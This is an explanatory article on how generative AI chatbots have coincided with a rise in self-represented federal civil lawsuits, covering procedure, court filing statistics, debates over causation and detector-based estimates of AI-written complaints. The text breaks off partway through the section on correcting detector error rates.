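# Generative AI and the Rise of Self-Represented Litigation

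## Going to court without a lawyer, and what chatbots changed

In the United States, anyone may bring or defend a civil lawsuit without a lawyer. American courts call such a person a pro se litigant (Latin for "for oneself"), while other countries mostly use the term self-represented litigant. For decades these cases were a small and steady share of federal cases, and the people who brought them usually lost. Their numbers have risen since 2023. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) report that self-represented cases made up 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, compared with a long-run average of about 11%. Chatbots such as ChatGPT became available to the public over the same years. These programs run on large language models, which write fluent text on request, including legal text.

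### One claim, from complaint to judgment

Suppose a warehouse worker believes that her employer fired her because of her race. Federal courts mainly hear disputes that arise under federal law and disputes between people from different states with more than $75,000 at stake. Her case qualifies because a federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids race discrimination at work. She must first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and once it sends her a notice of her right to sue, she has 90 days to do so. A lawyer would know the deadline and would tell her, before she spent anything, whether the case was worth bringing. Without a lawyer, she has to work out both herself, and the court clerk's office will not help. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in its *Non-Prisoner Pro Se Filer Instructions* (2026), warns that its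 clerk does not check whether a case belongs in federal court, may not give legal advice, and will not refund the filing fee if a judge dismisses the case.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint. According to the U.S. Courts guide *Civil Cases*, the complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has power over the dispute and asks for a remedy. A lawyer starts with what the statute requires the plaintiff to prove (for example, that a colleague of another race did the same thing and kept his job) and leaves out whatever does not help. A person without a lawyer tends to start with what happened. Courts supply blank forms, including one for job discrimination that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana lists in *Representing Yourself*, but a form has only headings and boxes, so the person filing must still work out which facts matter.

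The next step is paying the filing fee, which was $405 until the end of November 2026. Of that, $350 is set by statute and $55 was an administrative charge. The Judicial Conference, in its *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*, raised the administrative charge to $61 from December 1, bringing the total to $411. A person who cannot pay may apply to proceed *in forma pauperis* ("in the manner of a pauper"), and the court waives the fee if the judge agrees.

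If the court waives the fee, a judge reads the complaint before the employer learns of the case and must dismiss it if it is frivolous or malicious, states no valid legal claim, or seeks money from someone whom the law protects from paying. If the complaint survives, a U.S. marshal usually delivers it to the defendant. A plaintiff who paid the fee skips this screening but must arrange the delivery, called service of process, exactly as the rules require. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, in its *Pro Se Litigant Guide* (2024), cautions that a mistake in service can end the case and that a fee waiver does not automatically cover other costs, such as copies at 50 cents a page.

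The employer's lawyers will often respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that even if every fact in the complaint is true, the law gives her no claim. Federal judges ask whether the facts make the claim plausible, a stricter test than in most state courts, where a complaint need only tell the other side what the dispute is about. Her lawyer would answer with a brief citing earlier decisions in which judges let similar complaints go forward. Without a lawyer, she has to find those decisions, understand them, write the response before the deadline, and send the other side a copy with a signed certificate saying that she did. This is the first stage at which citations invented by a chatbot, as sometimes happens, matter a great deal, because the judge may accept or reject her argument based on the decisions she cites.

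If the case continues, the parties exchange evidence in a process called discovery. A lawyer would demand the personnel files of comparable colleagues and question the supervisor under oath, with a court reporter recording the testimony. A self-represented worker must draft those demands herself, answer the employer's, and pay the reporter if she wants to question anyone. In western North Carolina, she must also meet with the employer's lawyers to plan discovery, at what the court calls the "Initial Attorney's Conference."

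Few cases reach trial. According to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority end in a settlement or a judge's order. A judge can grant summary judgment, for example, when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts and the law favors one side. To defeat it, the worker must point to particular documents and testimony, not just repeat her complaint. At trial, she would have to convince the jury that her account is more likely true than not, while learning the rules of evidence as she went. The Western District of North Carolina offers a volunteer lawyer for settlement talks, but if the talks fail, she has to continue without one.

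### The right to appear alone, and its conditions

Congress wrote the right to represent oneself into section 35 of the Judiciary Act of 1789, which became law one day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights to the states. That right does not include a right to a lawyer. Under *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the government must provide counsel for criminal defendants who cannot afford it. The Supreme Court has refused to extend that rule to civil cases in general, even for a mother about to lose her parental rights (*Lassiter*, 1981).

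Judges do make one allowance for self-represented people, which is to read their filings generously. Under this duty, called liberal construction, a judge looks past technical defects and tries to find a valid claim if there is one. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), a suit by an Illinois prisoner who had written his own complaint, the Supreme Court held such papers to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". Liberal construction does little for a missed deadline or missing evidence. The guides from North Carolina and Indiana tell self-represented people that they must follow the same rules as attorneys.

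Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a litigant who has no lawyer, to sign every paper submitted to the court. The signer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the paper has no improper purpose such as harassment or delay, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after discovery. Anyone who breaks the rule risks sanctions, which can include paying the other side's legal fees. A judge can expect less research from a litigant without a lawyer than from a law firm, because the inquiry only has to be reasonable "under the circumstances". But every signer must make some inquiry, and the rule has no exception for AI-generated text.

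People go to court alone despite these odds mostly because they cannot afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal funding for civil legal aid, reports that low-income Americans get no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, a figure that Colbert repeats in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026). People with moderate incomes often cannot afford hourly fees either. Some plaintiffs' lawyers charge nothing up front and take a share of the winnings instead, so they choose cases with good prospects and large damages. A fired warehouse worker with modest lost wages and no incriminating email may be turned down by every lawyer she calls.

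### The record before chatbots

Most people who represent themselves do so in state court. State courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation, including nearly all evictions, divorces and debt collection, and going without a lawyer is normal there. Colbert gives an estimate that three in four state civil cases have at least one party without counsel, and Tahk (2023) quotes a range of 70% to 98% for some state courts. Going without a lawyer is harder in federal court, where the filing fee is about double the state median by Shah and Levy's figures and the complaint must meet the stricter plausibility test. The best long-run evidence still comes from federal courts, because they publish uniform records of every case, including whether the parties had lawyers, and state courts mostly do not.

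Prisoners need to be counted separately in the federal figures because they file large numbers of petitions against their convictions and prison conditions, nearly always without a lawyer and under separate fee rules. Including prisoners' cases, 28% of federal cases filed between 1999 and 2018 had a self-represented party, according to figures that Tahk quotes. The share was about 11% when prisoners' cases were excluded, and it hardly changed over two decades, even during the 2008 recession. This stable share is the baseline for most claims about AI's effect on the courts.

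Mitchell Levy (not the Levy of Shah and Levy) broke the non-prisoner cases down further in *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* (2018). Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 9% to 10% of cases, and defendants without lawyers appeared in about 2%. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 19% of job discrimination suits and 32% of other civil rights suits, but only 2% of product liability suits, where damages are large and lawyers are keen to take cases.

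Mitchell Levy's most widely repeated figures are those on case outcomes. The ABA Journal article *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017. The number is correct, but Levy counted only cases that ended in a final judgment for one side or the other. That excludes settlements, which may include some of the stronger claims.

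| Final judgments won by the plaintiff, 1998–2017 | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Both sides with lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| All non-prisoner federal civil cases | 4% | 51% |
| Job discrimination | 2% | 13% |
| Other civil rights | 2% | 18% |

Mitchell Levy points out that not all of that gap comes from the missing lawyer, since lawyers who work for a share of the winnings take the strong cases and leave people with weak ones to represent themselves. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning help at random. In one that he describes, on evictions in a Massachusetts court, about a third of tenants who received limited legal help kept their homes, compared with about two thirds of those who also had a lawyer to represent them. So lawyers do seem to change results, at least in housing cases, but the table above can't show how large the effect is.

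Courts had tried to close the gap with information. By 2011, 87 of the 90 federal districts that answered a survey offered at least one service for people without lawyers, such as handbooks, forms or access to electronic files. Mitchell Levy compared districts that had adopted particular services with those that had not, and found no significant improvement in how often self-represented people won. Win rates are a crude measure, and the services may still have made the process less confusing, but the result gives reason to doubt that better information alone will win cases.

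### What a language model changes

Those handbooks could not apply the law to a particular person's facts, and court staff are forbidden to, but a chatbot does it on request. The worker can type in what happened, ask whether she has a case and get a draft complaint in minutes, with headings, numbered paragraphs and the right statute, free or for a monthly subscription. Shah and Levy date the change mainly to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which could produce passable legal documents.

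Chatbots make legal drafting cheaper, which helps people who already meant to sue. They may also identify claims that their users had never heard of. Someone who asks about unpaid overtime and mentions in passing that she lost her job after a medical leave may get a paragraph on the federal law that protects such leave. Lawyers have always identified such claims at a first consultation, for people who could get one.

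AI can also help after the complaint is filed. When the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Matthew Brown, he defended himself largely without counsel, using a network of language models and specialized agents for research, drafting, discovery and preparing depositions. In his own account of the case, which Legal Theory Blog posted in *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026), he reports that the court granted the agency partial summary judgment on liability. His case shows that one determined person can now at least attempt many of the steps above, but he accepts that it does not show that AI can replace a lawyer.

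The way these systems produce text also explains why some of the cases they cite do not exist. A language model writes its answer a fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation based on patterns it learned from a huge body of writing. A legal citation has a fixed format of two names around a "v.", a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. *Haines v. Kerner*, 404 U.S. 519, appears in so many documents that the likely continuation is also the correct one. But a trial judge's ruling about a warehouse firing in Ohio may appear once in the training text, or never. If a user asks for a case on that point, a citation is still a likely continuation, and the model can produce one with plausible names and numbers that match no real decision. The generating step itself does not check the citation against a list of real cases.

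Many chatbots can now search the web or a legal database before they answer, which makes them less likely to invent a case entirely. But they still generate their descriptions of the cases they find in the same way, so they can attribute to a real decision a quotation that the judge never wrote. A lawyer can look up the case and has some sense of what it should hold. A self-represented litigant may not realize that she needs to check, because false citations look just like real ones. She is still responsible under Rule 11 for what she signs, and courts have begun to penalize litigants for filings with such errors.

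These filings also make more work for opposing lawyers and judges. Colbert, who worked at a defense firm in Minneapolis in the summer of 2025, describes complaints that were polished enough to need a full response but had flaws that made the response slow to write. The firm had to answer every claim, even one copied from a generic template, or risk giving up a defense, and someone had to check every citation. This is one person's experience on the defense side, without counts, and Colbert blames the shortage of affordable lawyers rather than the litigants. But the extra work is plausible, and it affects judges too. Liberal construction, which requires a judge to search these complaints for a valid claim, developed when they were short and rough. A judge has much more to search when a complaint runs to sixty fluent pages, and courts cannot hire more judges to do it because only Congress can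 create the posts.

That same fluency may get the fired worker's sound claim past screening and in front of a judge. The work of writing a complaint used to keep many people out of federal court, whether or not they had a good case, and chatbots make it easier for both groups to file.

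## Court statistics on lawsuits filed without a lawyer

The number of federal lawsuits involving someone without a lawyer has nearly doubled since chatbots arrived. Not counting prisoners' cases, these lawsuits averaged 23,210 a year between fiscal years 2005 and 2022 and reached 41,490 in fiscal year 2025. It is less clear how much of the increase AI caused, because household debt and federal policy changed over the same years.

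### The official counts

Each year the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes a table of how many cases in each federal district had at least one party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy took their headline figures from these tables and checked them against records of individual cases. Their data cover more than 4.5 million non-prisoner cases. The 2022 count below comes from *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), in which Zhang, Esposito and Yang of the AI company micro1 used the same tables.

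| Fiscal year | Non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party | Pro se share |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2022 | 22,234 | 11.6% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The flat share in 2023 is weak evidence against the AI explanation. The federal fiscal year ends on September 30, so fiscal 2023 started two months before ChatGPT came out and was nearly half over when GPT-4 did. Self-represented cases also grew by roughly a quarter that year, but the share stayed flat because cases with lawyers on both sides grew about as fast. In 2024, cases with lawyers fell, which made the share jump by more than the growth in self-represented cases alone would have. The counts of self-represented cases rose every year and are a better guide to timing than the shares.

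All of these figures leave out the Northern District of Florida, and including it would reverse the upward trend. That court handled a mass lawsuit over 3M's military earplugs, in which several hundred thousand people filed short standard complaints, most of them without a lawyer on record. For fiscal 2024, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* (2025) lists 54,675 self-represented non-prisoner cases nationwide, of which 23,197 were in Northern Florida. The next year's edition lists only 298 in the district. With Northern Florida included, the national share falls from 22.6% to 16.7% between the two years. The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributes part of a 26% drop in all civil filings in 2024 to the end of the earplug cases. Leaving the district out is reasonable because lawsuits over one product are weak evidence of how willing people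 generally are to sue without a lawyer. The exclusion barely changes the 2025 share, which is 16.7% with Northern Florida and 16.8% without it.

Shah and Levy calculate that self-represented cases account for 59% of the growth in federal civil litigation. They compare 2025 with the average for 2005 to 2022. Total filings were 31,170 above that average, and self-represented filings were 18,280 above it. The 59% share depends heavily on the starting point. Filings by lawyers were unusually low in 2022 and had grown by 21% by 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. Measured from 2022, self-represented cases account for only about 35% of the growth. Measured from 2019, they account for all of it, because cases with lawyers are down 3% and self-represented cases are up 62%. Self-represented cases grew much faster than the rest whichever starting point is used.

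### A second study with a different measure

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) uses about 2.8 million case records for fiscal years 2008 to 2025 from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. It compares cases from before and after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of non-prisoner cases with a plaintiff who had no lawyer rose from 11.33% before that date to 16.94% afterwards.

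Cohen-Sasson's figures are almost identical to Shah and Levy's largely by coincidence. Shah and Levy's 16.8% is for a single year and counts a case if anyone in it lacks a lawyer, including a defendant. Cohen-Sasson's 16.94% counts only plaintiffs without lawyers, which should make it lower, and averages nearly three years, including the early months when few people were using chatbots. It also covers only original filings, excluding cases transferred from another court. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, Cohen-Sasson's measure had reached 22.3%.

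Shah and Levy's check against the Federal Judicial Center's records also gives higher shares than the official tables, at 14.1% in 2022 and 19.9% in 2025. This is partly because those records include transfers and reopened cases, as Zhang and colleagues explain, and partly because Shah and Levy removed mass litigation everywhere, not just in Northern Florida, which excluded many cases brought by lawyers. So it is a mistake to compare a "before" figure from one series with an "after" figure from another. Within each series, the share rose five to seven points from 2022 to 2025.

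Cohen-Sasson also tested whether the rise was just an older trend continuing, using an interrupted time series. This method fits a line to the earlier quarters and checks whether the later ones jump above it or climb more steeply. Before ChatGPT, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers had been growing by only 0.08 percentage points a year. There was no clear jump at the release date, but the share then grew by 3 points a year. By the end of the period, it was about eight points above where the old trend would have put it. Allowing for the disruption of COVID hardly changed the result. If people took up AI tools over several years, a gradual rise would be expected, but many other gradual changes could also explain it.

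Adjusted for district and type of case, the odds that a plaintiff had no lawyer were 1.36 times as high after ChatGPT's release as before it. The unadjusted percentages imply a ratio of about 1.6, so some of the rise reflects a shift toward districts and case types where going without a lawyer was already common. Chatbots could have caused some of that shift. For example, if they led many more people to file civil rights suits on their own, those suits would make up a larger share of the total.

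### Who is filing, and about what

Plaintiffs account for nearly all of the increase. Shah and Levy count an average of 19,705 cases a year with a self-represented plaintiff between 2015 and 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Defendants have to respond to a lawsuit whether or not help is available, but plaintiffs can decide not to sue, so easier drafting would have its largest effect on the decision to sue.

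The rise is also uneven across types of case. Shah and Levy sorted 86 official case categories into two groups by how often people represented themselves before AI. The "simple" group includes general civil rights suits (51% self-represented before AI), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The "complex" group includes insurance, product liability and patent cases, all at 5% or less. After 2022, the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. Courts publish matching fill-in complaint forms for people without lawyers for 63% of the cases in the simple group and none in the complex group.

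This fits the idea that AI helps most where the main task is writing a clear account of what happened. But Shah and Levy define "simple" by how common self-representation already was, so part of the result follows from the definition. If self-representation grew by half in every category, one that started at 50% would gain 25 percentage points, while one that started at 4% would gain only 2. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues to show both percentage-point and relative changes, and its last column is calculated from their percentages.

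| Type of case | Self-represented plaintiffs, 2010–2022 average | Fiscal 2025 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | +12.4 | +48% |
| Other federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% | +10.3 | +92% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% | +4.5 | +22% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% | +2.5 | +60% |
| Torts (injury and damage) | 7.9% | 10.3% | +2.4 | +30% |
| Labor | 2.9% | 4.4% | +1.5 | +52% |
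| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | +0.5 | +17% |
| Social Security | 6.4% | 4.0% | −2.4 | −38% |

Contract and labor cases grew as fast as civil rights cases in percentage terms, which weakens the contrast between simple and complex cases but does not eliminate it. Intellectual property cases hardly changed, and Social Security cases fell, probably because representatives whose fees the law caps already handle most of those claims. The number of cases matters more for the courts' workload than the percentages do. Civil rights cases had roughly 10,000 more self-represented plaintiffs in 2025 than in an average earlier year, which is more than half of the total increase.

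Employment suits filed by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that count and a 69% increase in self-represented suits under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing.

In all but six states, more people filed lawsuits without a lawyer in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. A rise this widespread is unlikely to have a local cause, such as one court becoming friendlier to people without lawyers, but it could have a national one, such as the economy.

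The largest outlier is Vermont, where self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Almost all the new cases came from immigrants whose applications for green cards or other benefits had stalled. They asked the court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a duty, here deciding the application. Shah and Levy traced the surge to online communities that recommended Vermont's small, fast court and shared instructions for suing there. In one popular Reddit guide, an applicant described using Microsoft Copilot to write the first draft and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it.

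Leaving out Vermont lowers the 2024 share by only half a point, so the state could not have produced the national rise. But it shows unusually clearly how such a rise can happen. The applicants used AI to write their drafts, but they also had a real grievance, a recommended court and a set of instructions that other people had already tried. It is hard to say how many would have filed if any one of these had been missing.

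### New litigants or former clients

Self-representation can rise because more people decide to sue, which adds cases to the courts. It can also rise because people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer represent themselves, which mostly takes work away from lawyers.

Shah and Levy set out a simple economic model of the choice. A lawyer charges a price, *p*. To a particular client, the lawyer is worth the extra money that the client can expect to win with one, plus the time and effort that the client saves. The client hires the lawyer if that value is at least *p*. AI makes it easier to do the work alone and may improve the result, so it lowers the value of a lawyer by some amount, *a*. The people who change their minds are those for whom the lawyer was only just worth the price. The model therefore predicts

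$$\text{change in pro se share} \approx a \times f(p)$$

where *f(p)* is the density of people at the margin, meaning how many litigants there are, per dollar, whose value for a lawyer is close to the price. Suppose that 4% of litigants fall within each $1,000 band around the price, and that AI lowers the value of a lawyer by $1,500. The pro se share then rises by about 6 points. In patent cases almost everyone values a lawyer at far more than the price, so the density is low and the same chatbot changes very little.

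However, the formula holds the number of people who sue constant, so strictly it describes only people who drop their lawyers. Shah and Levy say their model also allows for new litigants, but the formula leaves out the increase they would cause.

Zhang and colleagues model the two groups separately. In their model, people represent themselves when a claim is large enough to justify the effort of drafting but too small to justify a lawyer's fee. As an invented example, suppose that drafting a case alone takes $2,000 worth of effort, a lawyer charges $8,000, and the chance of winning is 20% alone and 50% with the lawyer. People with claims between $10,000 and $20,000 will then go to court alone, while those with smaller claims will not sue and those with larger ones will hire the lawyer. If a chatbot halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between $5,000 and about $23,300. It now includes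 people with claims of $5,000 to $10,000, who would not otherwise have sued, and people with claims just above $20,000, who would otherwise have hired the lawyer.

The evidence suggests that the rise comes more from new litigants than from people dropping their lawyers. If people were mainly dropping their lawyers, the number of cases with lawyers should have fallen by about as much as the number without them rose. In Cohen-Sasson's data, self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT than before, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. Even if all 1,017 of those cases had been filed without a lawyer instead, they would explain less than half of the rise. Zhang and colleagues add that American households' real spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its 2010 to 2019 trend. This evidence is not conclusive, because lawyers could have lost some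 old clients while gaining new ones.

The rise seems to come mainly from new litigants rather than from a few people suing repeatedly. In a preliminary check based on last names, Shah and Levy found that existing litigants were filing more often, but that this effect was small compared with the effect of new litigants.

A father's account in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* shows why the groups can be hard to tell apart. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations and couldn't find one to take the cases, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025. He had wanted a lawyer, but he might not have sued at all without AI.

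### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Everyone with an internet connection got access to chatbots at the same time, so ordinary litigants can be compared only with those from earlier years, not with a group that lacked access. They argue that the share of lawsuits filed without a lawyer was steady for two decades, then rose almost everywhere, at the time and in the kinds of case that would be expected if chatbots were responsible. A detector also flags more complaints as AI-written each year. The researchers go further in interviews than in their papers. Cohen-Sasson, whose study also stops short of a causal claim, told Law360 Pulse that the surge "has to be something to do with the emergence of AI."

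Zhang and colleagues use prisoners as an approximate control group, because they file in the same districts before the same judges but generally have little access to chatbots. The study compares how the pro se share changed for prisoners and for everyone else within each of 89 districts. This removes anything that affected both groups in a district equally, such as a change in how clerks record cases. Relative to prisoners, the share among other litigants rose by 0.3 percentage points in fiscal 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The gap between the two groups had already been narrowing before 2022, because the prisoners' share was falling by about 0.2 points a year. The researchers also subtract that earlier trend, which lowers the 2025 figure to 5.7 points.

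Prisoners are an awkward comparison group, though, because about nine in ten of their petitions are already filed without a lawyer, so that share has little room to rise. It fell slightly in 2025, which probably accounts for some of the 6.6 points, since the share among other litigants rose by only 5.2 points from 2022.

Counting cases avoids this problem because the number of petitions has no upper limit. From fiscal 2024 to 2025, self-represented filings rose 7% among prisoners and 32% among everyone else outside Northern Florida. Appeals followed the same pattern in 2025, when U.S. Courts figures show that appeals by people without lawyers rose 28% in private civil cases but only 1% in prisoners' cases. This suggests that something changed mostly for people outside prison. It could be chatbots, but it could also be credit card debt or changes in federal enforcement.

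Jason Tashea, who works on technology and data at the National Center for State Courts, argues for those other causes in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. He accepts that people are using AI to write court papers, as they use it to write everything else, but he thinks nobody has shown that those people would have stayed out of court without it. The court data can partly test each of his four main points.

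He first points to household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, with more lower-income borrowers falling behind on payments. He argues that people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But those people would be defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell. Most debt collection also happens in state courts. Financial hardship could also lead people to bring their own suits without a lawyer, for example against a lender, but then one would expect more of them to ask the court to waive the filing fee. Cohen-Sasson found that the proportion of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. The growth has been fastest among people who could pay the fee, though many of them may have been unable to afford a lawyer.

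Tashea also argues that a bad economy has increased self-represented filings before. He says Shah and Levy's data show these filings rising 42% between 2008 and 2012, from 10% of federal cases to 14%. That is hard to reconcile with the official tables. In the 89 districts that Zhang and colleagues followed, the share never rose above 12.1% between 2005 and 2022. Gough and Taylor Poppe (2020), in *Unchanging Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court*, likewise found the rate steady through the recession. The 14% may come from the Federal Judicial Center's records, which show higher levels throughout. Law360 Pulse, reporting the same argument from Tashea, uses official data and gives a much smaller increase of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. The Great Recession probably did lead some people to file lawsuits without a lawyer. But it was the worst downturn in decades, and its effect in the official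 figures was still much smaller than the 86% increase between 2022 and 2025.

His third point is that filings started to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They did, but from the bottom of a pandemic slump. In the Federal Judicial Center's records, the pro se share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, then recovered to 14.1% in 2022. It first clearly exceeded its 2019 level in fiscal 2023, when it reached 14.9%, and then rose to 17.1% and 19.9%.

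Tashea's strongest point is that in 2025 the new administration cut back the agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people, so someone whose complaint an agency might once have taken up would now have to sue alone. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits and lost 70% of its attorneys. The largest one-year increase also came in 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. Tashea cites a court attorney in Minnesota who noticed about 50% more filings from non-prisoners starting in March 2025. The official tables show a roughly similar rise, with self-represented non-prisoner cases in Minnesota increasing 41% over the fiscal year, from 314 to 443.

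Even so, the retreat from enforcement can explain only part of the national rise. Almost half of the increase in cases since 2022 had already happened by September 2024, before the election. Self-representation also grew in areas where those agencies play little role, such as contract cases, where it rose from an average of 4.2% to 6.0% by fiscal 2024. Immigration policy also affected the figures. Zhang and colleagues note that petitions from people in immigration detention came to dominate their category in 2025.

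AI is the most likely main cause of the rise. The increase is much larger than any in the previous two decades, it got steeper as chatbot use spread, and it is strongest among people who choose to sue and have to write their own complaint. Debt does not explain the rise well. Federal policy probably added to the jump in 2025, but no study has separated its effect from AI's. Researchers could do this by asking a sample of new litigants how they prepared their complaints and what they would have done without AI, but neither Cohen-Sasson nor Shah and Levy surveyed litigants.

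### Outside the federal courts

Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger in state courts because filing is easier there than in federal court. One reason to doubt this is that where most cases already involve someone without a lawyer, the share has little room to grow. Another is that many of those people are defendants in eviction and debt cases, who did not choose to be in court. AI might change whether they respond to a lawsuit, but that would not show up in a count of new filings.

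Small claims filings in California, the only state series that Zhang and colleagues examined, did not rise through mid-2025. Small claims courts handle minor disputes, lawyers generally may not appear at the hearing, and a case starts with a short standard form. A chatbot saves very little work there, so the lack of a rise is what we would expect if AI increases filings elsewhere by making documents easier to draft. It also counts somewhat against the idea that financial pressure has made people readier to sue in general, since small claims court is the cheapest place to sue.

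## Measuring AI-written text in court complaints

Court statistics show who had a lawyer, but not who used AI to write a complaint. Three studies have therefore looked for signs of AI in the complaints themselves, and all three found a steep rise after ChatGPT's release. Their estimates range from about 14% to 72% of complaints, partly because they cover different courts, years and groups of litigants.

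### How detectors work

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. One common kind uses its own language model to measure how likely each fragment of a document is given the words before it, then averages the results. Chatbots write by choosing likely continuations, so their text should be more predictable to another model than a person's is, and a high average counts as a sign of AI. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) show that this average can mislead, because predictability separates human from machine writing better in some stretches of text than in others.

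Pangram, a commercial detector that Shah and Levy used, instead learned to tell human and AI text apart by training on large numbers of examples of each. Both kinds of detector produce a score, and the user must decide how high a score counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text by mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written documents that the detector wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI-written documents that it misses.

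Legal writing makes both errors more likely. Many complaints contain some version of "Plaintiff repeats and realleges the foregoing paragraphs as if fully set forth herein." A lawyer copies the sentence from an earlier complaint, and a chatbot reproduces it because it appeared thousands of times in the training text. Nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether a lawyer or a chatbot wrote it, and a detector that measures predictability may label the lawyer's copy as AI-written. In Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026), researchers who tested detectors on court papers add that the law's narrow vocabulary gives detectors less evidence, and that companies may not have trained their detectors on legal writing.

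Human readers also have trouble identifying AI-written text. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* lists signs of AI such as very uniform sentence lengths and no typos. A careful lawyer's work can have both features, and the guide warns that these "red flags are not proof."

### Pangram on 1,600 federal complaints

Shah and Levy ran Pangram on 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. The complaints came from CourtListener's RECAP archive, a free public collection of federal court papers. For each one, they picked a random day and then a random civil case from that day, and took the first document on the docket, which is nearly always the complaint. They skipped prisoners' cases, documents not labeled as a complaint or petition, and files with almost no readable text. They also removed the header that the courts' electronic system adds to every document.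 They counted a complaint as flagged if Pangram gave any probability above zero that its contents were AI-generated, so the results measure how many complaints contain any AI text, including those only partly written by a chatbot.

The last column of the table gives the 95% range, calculated from the counts with the Wilson method that Shah and Levy also use.

| Year of complaint | Flagged | Share | 95% range |
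|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0.0–0.7% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0–15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3–23.9% |

The first row is a test of the detector. Pangram flagged one complaint in 800, almost certainly by mistake, because hardly anyone could have drafted a complaint with a chatbot in those years. Each later figure has a wide margin of error because it comes from a sample of 200, but the ranges for 2023 and 2026 are too far apart for chance to explain the rise.

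The 18% figure covers complaints by both lawyers and self-represented people, and lawyers probably wrote most of them. RECAP collects court papers through a browser extension that uploads a copy of each one its users open. These users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, so self-represented cases make up a smaller share of the archive than of the courts' caseload. If self-represented people wrote 12% of the sample and all of them used a chatbot, a third of the flagged complaints would still have come from lawyers.

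Shah and Levy therefore think 18% is too low for federal complaints as a whole, if self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do. They also considered whether the estimate could be too high, for example because chatbots were telling users to upload their complaints to CourtListener, but they could not get any popular chatbot to give this advice.

Shah and Levy did not measure AI use among self-represented people separately, but press coverage can easily obscure this. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that "One in five complaints now contains AI-generated text" directly after saying that lawsuits without a lawyer have nearly doubled. A reader could reasonably conclude that the one-in-five figure describes those lawsuits.

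### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The flagged share differs from the true share of complaints with AI text because detectors make mistakes in both directions. Flagged complaints include the AI-written ones that the detector catches and the human-written ones that it flags wrongly. If *T* is the true share, *FPR* the false-positive rate and *FNR* the false-negative rate, then

$$\text{flagged share} = T \times (1 - FNR) + (1 - T) \times FPR$$

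and solving for *T* gives

$$T = \frac{\text{flagged share} - FPR}{1 - FNR - FPR}$$

Shah and Levy's early years put the false-positive rate at 1 in 800, or 0.125%. For the false-negative rate, they cite a comparison of four detectors in which Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI texts. With the higher of those two rates, the true share in early 2026 is

$$T = \frac{0.18 - 0.00125}{1 - 0.038 - 0.00125} \approx 18.6\%$$

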